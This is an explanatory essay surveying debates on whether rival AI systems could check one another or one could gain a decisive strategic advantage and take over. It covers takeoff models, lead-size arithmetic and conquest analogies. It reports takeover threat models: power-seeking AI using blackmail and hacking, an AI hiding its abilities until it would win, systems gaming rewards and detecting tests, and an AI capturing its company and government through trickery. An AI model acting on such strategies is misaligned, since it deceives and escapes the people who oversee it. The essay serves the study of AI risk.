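# Could AI systems hold each other in balance? Strategic advantage, stable equilibria and the assumptions that rule them out

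## What a strategic advantage is and what a stable balance would require

Researchers who study AI risk consider a future in which different companies and governments run several AI systems that match or far exceed human ability. They ask whether any one of those systems could take control of the others and of humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long analysis written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the means such a system might use: hacking, extra computing power, money, people it pays or blackmails, automated factories and, in the end, weapons. Each of these runs into obstacles, and Carlsmith warns that a system that seeks power is far from certain to get it.

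Other AIs might keep a powerful AI in check, as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested in a talk at Stanford in October 2007. He said humans would probably fail to keep watch over machines that think faster than they do, "but AIs could monitor AIs". He pictured a large ecology of machines and people under a shared constitution that each member had its own reasons to enforce. A transcript of his answer appears in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's book is also the best-known source of the contrary worry, that one system could pull so far ahead that no one would be left to enforce anything.

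### Why an AI might try

An AI can seek power without bearing anyone ill will, because more money, more computing power and protection against shutdown usually help with whatever it is trying to do. Carlsmith calls these instrumental incentives, meaning reasons to want something as a means to something else, and expects them in systems that make plans and understand how the world works. They become dangerous in a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what the people it affects want. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with spilled nuclear waste, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

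How an AI would acquire such goals is less obvious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. They also cite evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards, and that the most advanced ones can often tell when they are being tested.

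None of this makes a grab for power certain. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, objects that an AI with several goals may find that controlling the world is a poor way to serve them all. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident in either direction. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. The question of balance can leave that dispute open, because it is about whether an AI that does try to take power would succeed.

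### Decisive advantage and the words for who wins

The usual term for a winning position is *decisive strategic advantage*. Bostrom defines it in his 2014 book as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world ...".

By that definition, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology able to win the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Wu similarly argues that an AI's dominance may depend on its lead over its rivals rather than on reaching a fixed level of ability. So a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking) could have no decisive advantage if it shares the world with others like it. Carlsmith adds that the defenders will also differ from those of 2021, since a world with such systems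 would probably have AI tools for detecting and resisting them.

How much superiority an AI needs depends on how strictly "sufficient" is defined. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) defines it as having an effective counter to every possible move by the opponents. An AI that would probably win a war doesn't meet that definition, and a cautious AI might well wait to act until it does.

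An actor that fully used such an advantage could create a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton, and that surveillance and other security technology might make it permanent.

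Bostrom allows that a moral code, as well as a ruler, could be a singleton if it enforced itself everywhere and coordinated everyone closely enough. By that standard, Omohundro's constitution would come close to being a singleton if it worked very well, even though no single machine in it is in charge.

*Unipolar* and *multipolar* are the better words for describing how many actors are in charge. In a unipolar outcome one actor ends up in control, while in a multipolar outcome several actors keep enough power that none controls the rest. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply these terms to superintelligences and ask whether one or several will shape the future. Wu sets stricter conditions for the multipolar case. The AIs must have different goals, none may be able to destroy or control another, and this must last for a significant time, though not necessarily forever.

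*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may last days or decades. Many writers expect *recursive self-improvement* to drive it, with AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research. Carlsmith distinguishes whether a takeoff is fast, whether it breaks with earlier trends, and whether it leaves one actor with far better AI than anyone else. Each can happen without the others, so a very fast takeoff could still leave half a dozen projects level with one another. Carlsmith also notes that feedback loops can peter out.

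### Equilibrium is not yet stability

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which, if any actor tries to dominate, the others can stop it. The balance is an *equilibrium* if no actor would gain by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs the same. It is a *stable* equilibrium if it also recovers from moderate shocks, such as one actor suddenly growing stronger.

An invented example shows the difference. Two AIs, A and B, each have 100 units of capability, a measure that combines computing power, money and skill. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least twice the defender's capability, and a failed attack leaves the attacker much worse off. Neither AI gains by attacking, so this is an equilibrium. If a lucky discovery then raises A to 120, an attack would still fail, and whether the balance lasts depends on how the two AIs grow.

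| What each AI adds every year | A and B after nine years | A's capability relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 210 and 190 | 1.1 times |
| 10% of what it has | 283 and 236 | 1.2 times |
| The square of what it has, divided by 1,000 | 906 and 429 | 2.1 times |

All three rules give an AI with 100 units the same 10 units in its first year, and all three keep A and B equal if they start equal. They differ in what happens to the balance after the shock. When each AI adds a flat 10 units a year, the gap matters less every year and the balance recovers. When each adds 10%, A stays 1.2 times as strong as B indefinitely. The balance survives without recovering, and four such discoveries in a row would take A past the threshold. Under the squared rule, A passes the threshold in the ninth year without another discovery.

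Growth that feeds on itself this strongly is a serious possibility, but it doesn't have to reach infinity by some date, as people often imagine. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that reaching infinity in finite time is harder than recent economic models suggest. It requires the generation time, which is the time for one trip around the loop in which AI helps build better AI, to shrink rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. The squared rule, under which A still wins, belongs to that class because its generation time stays at one year.

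The balance may also repair itself too late. Takahashi assumes that temporary imbalances between rivals even out, except when one agent gains resources by chance and turns them into a decisive advantage before the others catch up. The imbalance then becomes permanent. In the example, a discovery that took A straight from 100 to 200 would end the balance immediately, even under the flat rule.

In game theory, an equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a system drifts towards it. After a small push within the basin, the system returns to the equilibrium, but a push over the edge sends it somewhere else. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) draws on models in which the most likely long-run outcome is an equilibrium that small random disturbances fail to dislodge. But reaching that equilibrium can be extremely slow, and in some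 models the time grows exponentially with the number of actors, so the system may remain in a worse state for a long time. A long quiet period among rival AIs would therefore be weak evidence that their balance was stable.

### Balance between whom?

"Balance of power" can mean a balance among AIs, between AIs and humans, or between the states that own AIs. People often use arguments about one kind of balance to draw conclusions about another.

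A balance among AIs does not by itself make humanity safe, though that is the most tempting inference to draw. Under the rule from the example above, if three AIs have 100 units each and humanity has 5 in total, no AI can overpower another, but each could overpower humanity. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who remain at the mercy of humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. On Carlsmith's account, what matters is whether humans have been "left out". Humans could also lose control without a dramatic seizure of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a path on which people cede control gradually, as AI systems replace them across the economy, politics and society.

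Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think humanity would be better off among many superintelligences than under one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. People might then survive as junior members of a coalition, much as small states do in international politics. Wu adds that an AI may block a rival's attempt to exterminate humans because the extermination would help the rival more than it would help that AI.

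The weak point of the thought experiment is the figure of a tenth, which comes from the law of large numbers and so requires the draws to be roughly independent. If most developers use the same training methods and those methods share a flaw, a thousand AIs may amount to a single draw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who hold their conclusion tentatively, themselves point out that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders. It is also unclear whether humans could deliberately play AIs off against each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which models a single AI facing a united humanity, describes such interactions as difficult to formalise.

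Writers apply the same terms to states. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to disarm all its rivals easily. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, speak of a state's "strategic monopoly". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that such an advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine the threat of nuclear retaliation. These accounts assume that the winning government still controls its own AI, which Rendall and colleagues question. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the head of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". The United States and China could remain evenly matched, neither able to disarm the other, while both lost control of their AI systems. It is also possible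 for one government to dominate all the others while people keep control of every AI.

### Five quantities

Whether any of these balances would hold turns on five quantities.

- The length of the lead, meaning the time by which one AI project is ahead of the next. Bostrom's argument about a single front-runner compares this time with the length of the takeoff.
- Whether growth compounds. If AI research by AIs feeds on itself, Amadori and colleagues report, proponents of the dominance doctrine expect even a small lead to widen without limit; with diminishing returns, which Wu thinks possible, the followers close in.
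- The offence-defence balance, or how cheap it is to attack compared with defending against the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure it in time, by asking how long an AI needs to prepare each.
- The combined power of all AIs against that of humans. Money, factories, weapons and control over computers count here as well as intelligence.
- How well AIs can cooperate, both with one another and with people. Cooperation can restrain a strong AI or unite several AIs against humanity, and it can founder on a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later be able to break it and gain. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a bargaining model of war to argue that such problems are especially likely between AIs and humans.

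## A single front-runner: Bostrom's argument and its critics

Bostrom's argument for a single winner combines two of these quantities, the length of the lead and the way growth compounds. In *Superintelligence* he compares one AI project's lead over the next with the length of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far ahead. Bostrom thinks a takeoff of decades is the least likely kind, though he doesn't rule it out. A takeoff of months or a few years is the hard case, but he thinks one project could win then too, even if its nearest rival was already in the middle of its own.

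### Effort, resistance and the crossover

Bostrom writes the speed at which a system becomes more intelligent as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so a highly recalcitrant system improves little even with great effort. Neither has a unit of measurement, and Bostrom offers the formula as an aid to reasoning.

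The effort to improve an AI system comes from the project's staff, from the rest of the world, whose discoveries the project can use, and from the system itself. A weak system contributes almost nothing. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two sources combined. After that, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

He gives an example of how strong this loop could be. Suppose constant outside effort has been doubling a system's ability every 18 months, which is possible only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. At the crossover, the system contributes as much work as the outsiders, and recalcitrance keeps falling as before. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as able. At 18 months the formula gives infinity, which means only that the system would have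 hit some physical limit first. At that point, a rival on the same curve but one month behind would be about 25 times as able as it was at its own crossover.

The example depends on low recalcitrance, and much of Bostrom's case for that concerns unused resources that a new AI could exploit. If it reached human ability on a single cheap computer, a million dollars would buy thousands more. If it could read as well as a ten-year-old but at machine speed, it could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the online reading group on the book, a participant objected that developers would use up such resources on the way to human ability. This was a good prediction, since companies now train language models on much of the internet, using very expensive computers, from the start. Bostrom had allowed for part of this himself,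 writing that the first human-level machine might need supercomputers that would be expensive to duplicate.

His worked example of a race doesn't depend on those resources. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. The two takeoffs overlap for half a year, but when the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors and form a singleton. He compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, whose gap widens when the first passes the top and starts down the other side.

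The result depends heavily on when the crossover happens. If it came in month three, followed by nine months of steady doubling, the rival would already be past the crossover when the leader finished, and would trail by six months of ordinary doublings.

Bostrom writes that copying could also narrow the gap, since followers can usually imitate a leader easily. But a follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's ideas at all, and a leader may be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. He adds that an AI would keep secrets more easily than a company, because it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire.

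### What a lead is worth

One formula makes it possible to compare these cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is an AI's capability, k sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further gains. In Bostrom's terms, if effort is proportional to A^s and recalcitrance to A^r, then p = s − r. The three growth rules for A and B in the previous section were yearly versions of p = 0, 1 and 2.

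Suppose two AIs follow the same law and the leader started a time L earlier. The follower is then always a time L behind the leader. For any p except 1, A^(1−p) changes by (1−p)k per unit of time, and the rest follows from that.

When p is below 1, A^(1−p) rises steadily for both AIs. The leader's head start adds a fixed amount, (1−p)kL, to a growing number, so the ratio between the two AIs shrinks towards 1. When p equals 1, growth is exponential, and the leader stays ahead by a constant factor of 2^(L/D), where D is the doubling time. When p is above 1, the exponent 1−p is negative, so A^(1−p) falls steadily, and A becomes infinite when A^(1−p) reaches zero. The leader reaches that point first, and the ratio between the two AIs grows without limit as the leader approaches it.

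The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's when the leader is three months ahead and each AI's capability starts out growing at a rate of one doubling every three months.

| Value of p | When the follower starts | Three months later | Five months after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 2.3 times | 4.5 times | 31 times |

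At p = 0.5, the leader's advantage falls to 1.15 times after three years, so its best chance to act comes early. At p = 1.5, the formula makes the leader's capability infinite in its ninth month. A real AI's capability would stay finite, partly because the smooth formula assumes that every improvement immediately helps with the next one, and Ord's work on generation times shows how much depends on that assumption. But under the formula, the leader is already 31 times as capable some weeks before that point.

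The doubling time matters as much as p. A three-month (13-week) lead gives a factor of 2 if the doubling time is three months, but a factor of 2^13, or 8,192, if it is one week. Two people who agree that growth is exponential can therefore still disagree about who wins.

This also exposes a gap in the dominance doctrine, whose proponents expect exponential progress to widen even a small lead without limit. Under exponential growth the absolute difference does widen without limit, but the ratio stays fixed. If the ratio decides a conflict, the doctrine holds only if p is above 1 or the doubling time is much shorter than the lead. Some people in the industry have believed something similar. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

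The formula leaves out attack and defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a model around these, and in it the length of the takeoff does not affect who wins if it is the same for every project. The formula also treats each project as if it grew independently of the others, and this assumption drew the earliest and most persistent criticism.

### Does progress stay in one place?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts, with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in one AI's abilities. Yudkowsky predicted that the jump would be "fast", meaning weeks or hours, and "local", meaning that one system would end up far smarter than anything else. He noted that most critics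 objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that the jump would happen in one place.

In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) took Yudkowsky to be arguing that a machine that can rewrite its own code grows faster as it gets smarter, and that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, whatever its starting point. Yudkowsky's own version put more weight on what does the improving. Evolution built the human brain, and humans used it to invent science, but they haven't yet used science to redesign the brain. An AI could use its discoveries to redesign itself. If someone asked it to improve a method of storing and retrieving memories that it also used itself, it could adopt the new method and return to work with a better memory.

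Yudkowsky compared such a loop to a nuclear chain reaction, whose outcome can depend on a tiny difference. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006 more, it explodes. He therefore expected an AI's progress to be either flat or explosive, with a smooth rise possible only in a narrow range. The growth law's behavior also changes sharply at p = 1.

Hanson tested this against history. He reasoned that if changes to whatever does the improving mattered most, human culture should have raised growth far more than anything since, and writing and science should have driven the next jumps. But the changes in growth rate that came with the first humans, with farming and with industry look similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky answered that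 population and output are poor measures of how fast a process invents things. For instance, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy, and the land would then support fewer wolves. The answer is fair, but it leaves little historical evidence that could confirm or refute his theory. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect the theory to.

Hanson's economic objection is harder to answer. He set it out most fully in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in a review of Bostrom's book. To take over the world, a project must improve its software faster than everyone else combined. Feedback might help it do so, but if the same feedback helps outsiders nearly as much, the project gains little on them. If it keeps its discoveries secret, it loses the income it could have earned by selling them. Hanson compared the idea to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears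 that industry is coming and imagines forging an industry for himself and waving it about in the town square. Industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson likewise sees intelligence as a large collection of separate mental tools, and he thinks minds improve as cities do, through countless details and never through one brilliant theory.

Katja Grace noticed that Bostrom's own model partly supports this objection. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

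Yudkowsky answered the picture of many separate tools by pointing to the chimpanzee. Its brain has much the same large-scale structure as a human's, yet no one can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. He took this as a sign that modest changes to the underlying machinery can matter more than any amount of accumulated knowledge.

Developments since then have raised problems for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson guessed in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". But Amadori and colleagues report that an OpenAI model came second in the world finals of a programming contest in 2025, and language models learn a huge range of skills from one general training process rather than from tools built one by one. Hanson also wrote that most progress in software depends on cheaper hardware, which fits the past decade well. The close race between several companies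 fits his view too, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because the run-up to a local explosion could look the same.

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, still argues that a jump of the kind Yudkowsky described is unlikely because it would need three rare things together: a very lumpy advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. One reader replied that the first two are closely connected, since an AI able to improve itself would produce the lump. If Hanson means to multiply the odds, that connection weakens his argument considerably. Hanson also extrapolates from past economic transitions that the next one would last about a decade, which he thinks is enough time to notice AIs that misbehave. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that the past transitions show a trend but disputes that the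 next one must follow it.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes a middle position. He expects AI to transform the world but doubts that it will do so all at once. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still extremely fast by ordinary standards, as Hanson put the doubling time in 2014 at 15 years. Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an AI capable of taking over, someone will build a slightly weaker one that is already worth a lot of money. By the time the stronger one arrives, many people will have used the weaker one, invested in it and improved their defences with it.

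In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, Christiano also roughly estimated how far a small project would have to jump. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output. Another commenter, diegocaleiro, replied that the team wouldn't need to outproduce everyone, because it could steal or gain control of the armies. Christiano thought AI was better suited to making things than to war, and he expected governments to confiscate a dominant firm's assets before it could plunder the world.

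He allowed an exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else and few people saw it coming, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give one actor a decisive advantage, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Kokotajlo (2019) describes, but disagrees with, the wider view that people often cite Christiano to support. On this view, growth will be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and many projects will share in it by trading with one another and stealing one another's technology, so someone will always be only slightly behind the leader.

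Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents this dispute as a sequel to the one with Hanson. Yudkowsky replies that a gradual rise in ability may not have a gradual effect on the world. Engineers might build AI that can drive cars a few years before AI becomes dangerous, but persuading governments to allow the cars on the road could take longer than that. The profits and the warning that Christiano expects might then never come. A misaligned AI might also hide its abilities. If it is growing steadily stronger but would lose a fight today, it has good reason to behave well until it would win. Humans would then see a sudden change even though the AI's abilities had risen smoothly.

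The growth law also suggests that a slow start doesn't guarantee that rivals will stay close in capability. A three-month lead makes the front-runner about 1.04 times as capable as its rival when capability doubles every four years, and about 1.2 times as capable when it doubles every year. If the doubling time falls to a month, the same lead makes it 8 times as capable. Rivals will stay close only if leads shrink along with the doubling time.

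### Diminishing returns

Other critics accept that a project could improve itself but deny that the loop is strong enough. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, supposes that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, just as the system's own effort does. The two cancel out, so intelligence eventually grows by a fixed amount per year. That is the case p = 0, in which a lead matters less and less. Benthall wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom writes that the easiest improvements often come first, and that a fast takeoff could still happen under moderately rising recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough.

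Benthall then looks in detail at prediction, an ability any strategist needs. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can also calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can sensibly improve its starting beliefs only by learning from data, which has to come from outside. So an AI that only rewrites its own code soon stops getting better at prediction, and to improve further it needs more computers and more observations of the world.

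Benthall admits that the argument is not decisive. It implies that self-improvement has a limit but doesn't establish how high that limit is, and a limit far above human ability would be little comfort. An AI able to earn money could also buy the hardware and collect the data it needs. The argument is more convincing as a reason to expect slower self-improvement, because buying chips and running experiments takes time.

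Beren Millidge, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made a more up-to-date case in January 2026. He thinks the returns to improving AI are probably sublinear, meaning that doubling the input less than doubles the result. Developers have to keep multiplying the resources they use to train language models to get each further equal drop in errors. The algorithms seem to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, even though the money and people devoted to them have grown very quickly. Millidge acknowledges that computer chips are a counterexample, since their performance rose exponentially for decades without, as far as he knows, spending and staff growing to match throughout that period.

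Millidge also argues that a leader can pull decisively ahead only if the doubling time is much shorter than its lead. Early arguments for an intelligence explosion imagined an AI thinking at the speed of a computer processor, billions of steps a second. Present systems produce at most a few thousand words or word-fragments a second, and larger ones are slower. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a six-month lead would put a developer one or two generations ahead, which is useful but hardly an explosion. New power stations and chip factories take even longer to build.

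I don't know of a reply that fully answers the point about training time. The point about returns is weaker, because errors in predicting text are a poor guide to practical ability, and a small reduction in them may be very useful to a researcher who uses the model. Yudkowsky also answered the general argument in 2008, when he pointed out that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from ape to human, though he called this mere reasoning by analogy. Millidge holds his view tentatively. Developers may find ways for an AI to learn continuously, as people do, without training a new model from scratch, and they can already improve the software around a model much faster than the model itself.

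### Evidence and forecasts

p is hard to measure because AI companies add researchers, chips and AI tools at the same time. Other fields show at least that more effort doesn't reliably bring faster progress. *Superintelligence 6* compares government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of how well the technologies were doing. Some of those measures follow a nearly straight line through the rise in funding.

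The same post uses an example to show how far off the crossover might be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, Google's products would have to do nearly everything its employees do. Automating one large task has a limited effect for the same reason. If writing code were 40% of the work in a laboratory and AI did all of it instantly, research could go at most 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

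Forecasters disagree about what would happen if AI did all the work of research. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, part of an exchange about a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a best guess that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, with a 10 to 20% chance of a much larger speedup. In 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that the length of the tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a three-month lead means being able to complete tasks about 1.3 times as long. If progress ran three to five times as fast, the same lead would mean tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long. Task length is a crude measure of power, but a lead of that size falls between one that rivals can ignore and one that decides the contest.

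The question may become testable soon. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones. Coding is only part of research, so automating it might not close the loop. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk by a writer who worries about superintelligence, calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who share that worry.

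Humans could lose out well before p reaches 1. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI-driven research would force decisions far faster than human institutions can manage, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Several AI projects could stay level with one another through such a period while the governments meant to oversee them fell behind.

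## How long a lead is enough: past conquests and the AI race of 2026

An AI project could be three months ahead of its nearest rival and twice as capable without anyone knowing whether that lead was enough to take over the world. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked to history to estimate how large a lead would be enough. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepts Christiano's slogan that the AI transition will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but argues that there would still be at least a 30% chance that one AI project could take over the world if it chose to.

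Kokotajlo starts from the claim that a thirty-year lead was often overwhelming in the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes of any given year could shoot down those of thirty years earlier, limited only by their ammunition. To compare states, he uses chess ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state stood at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. A handful of states stayed near the front together and kept one another in check, so none took over the world.

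If technology advances ten times as fast, thirty years of progress takes three years. At a hundred times the speed, it takes about four months. Kokotajlo also thinks a project could build such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, which Hanson had said was necessary. In his model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the leader needs only the largest stock of secret discoveries. He expects secrets to leak at little more than today's rate, because people will still staff the companies. He also expects investors to be patient, since DeepMind was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

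In Kokotajlo's scenario the leader starts a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. With Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times, six months equal 5 to 50 years, so the leader reaches the thirty-year mark only towards the fast end of that range.

The historical premise is loose. Kokotajlo writes that he is no historian, and the ratings are his guesses. Sinking an old fleet is also a much smaller task than governing the countries that built it.

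### The step that failed

Kokotajlo found a different mistake himself a few months later. He had measured a lead in ideas in his model and in years in his comparison with the Industrial Revolution, and had treated the two as the same. Suppose public research produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader holds 100 that nobody else has. Its rivals will reach the leader's current total in a year, or in about five weeks if public research speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year.

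How much this hurts the leader depends on where its progress comes from. If every project relied on its own discoveries, a follower would stay a fixed time behind, as under the growth law in the previous section. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. He thinks it is more realistic to assume that the leader produces perhaps a tenth of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, which is like a strong wind pushing both cars.

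The table takes the two extremes for a leader that starts one year ahead.

| Speed of progress | Lead that gives decisive advantage | Leader's lead if each project relies on its own ideas | Leader's lead if nearly all new ideas are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 30 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 100 times faster | 4 months | 1 year | 4 days |

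At 30 times the industrial pace, a leader that relies on its own ideas gains the lead it needs without doing anything special. A leader that relies on public research has only a thirtieth of the lead it needs at any pace, so acceleration doesn't help it. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

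Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough at those speeds, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology. He also thinks a single company could get there if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A reader asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas after all, rather than the lead in time, and he thought this was possible. But that would support the argument less than it seems to, because a hundred secret ideas are a 10% advantage on top of 1,000 shared ones and only a 1% advantage on top of 10,000.

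Kokotajlo also explained that he had imagined a company's own AI gaining control of the company, which would then gain control of the US government from inside through lobbying, activism and some trickery. He had never imagined the company fighting the United States. His favourite precedents for small groups capturing large states come from the sixteenth century.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, according to Kokotajlo's separate essay on these conquests. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had over 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When a larger Spanish force arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the city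 rose against him, and he escaped with heavy losses.

Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, a city that resented Aztec rule. About 99% of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlán were not Spanish. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, 67 horses. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. He had some 40,000 men stationed nearby and, in the book's words, "felt he had little to fear". The Spaniards ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom in gold and executed him anyway. With local allies they took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533, but they did not put down the last of the resistance until 1572.

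Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped his king draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles the enemy had more cannon. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year and he secured Hormuz only in 1515.

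Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain all this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would hardly have conquered Mexico. He attributes the difference to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the invaders had learned from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and on the African coast. He infers that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology to win, and might not need any new physical technology.

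Smallpox is the obvious alternative explanation. One critic of the essay points out that an epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac around 1526, and then his chosen heir, which caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. The critic cites an estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. In Africa, where the local people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans could not conquer the interior until the late nineteenth century.

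Kokotajlo answers that even if nine in ten defenders had died, the rest would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by about a thousand to one, instead of ten thousand to one. He adds that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had first taken the capital, that it also killed his allies, and that Afonso had no help from disease. The critic replies that such an epidemic weakens an army far more than the deaths alone would, because it also wrecks the chain of command.

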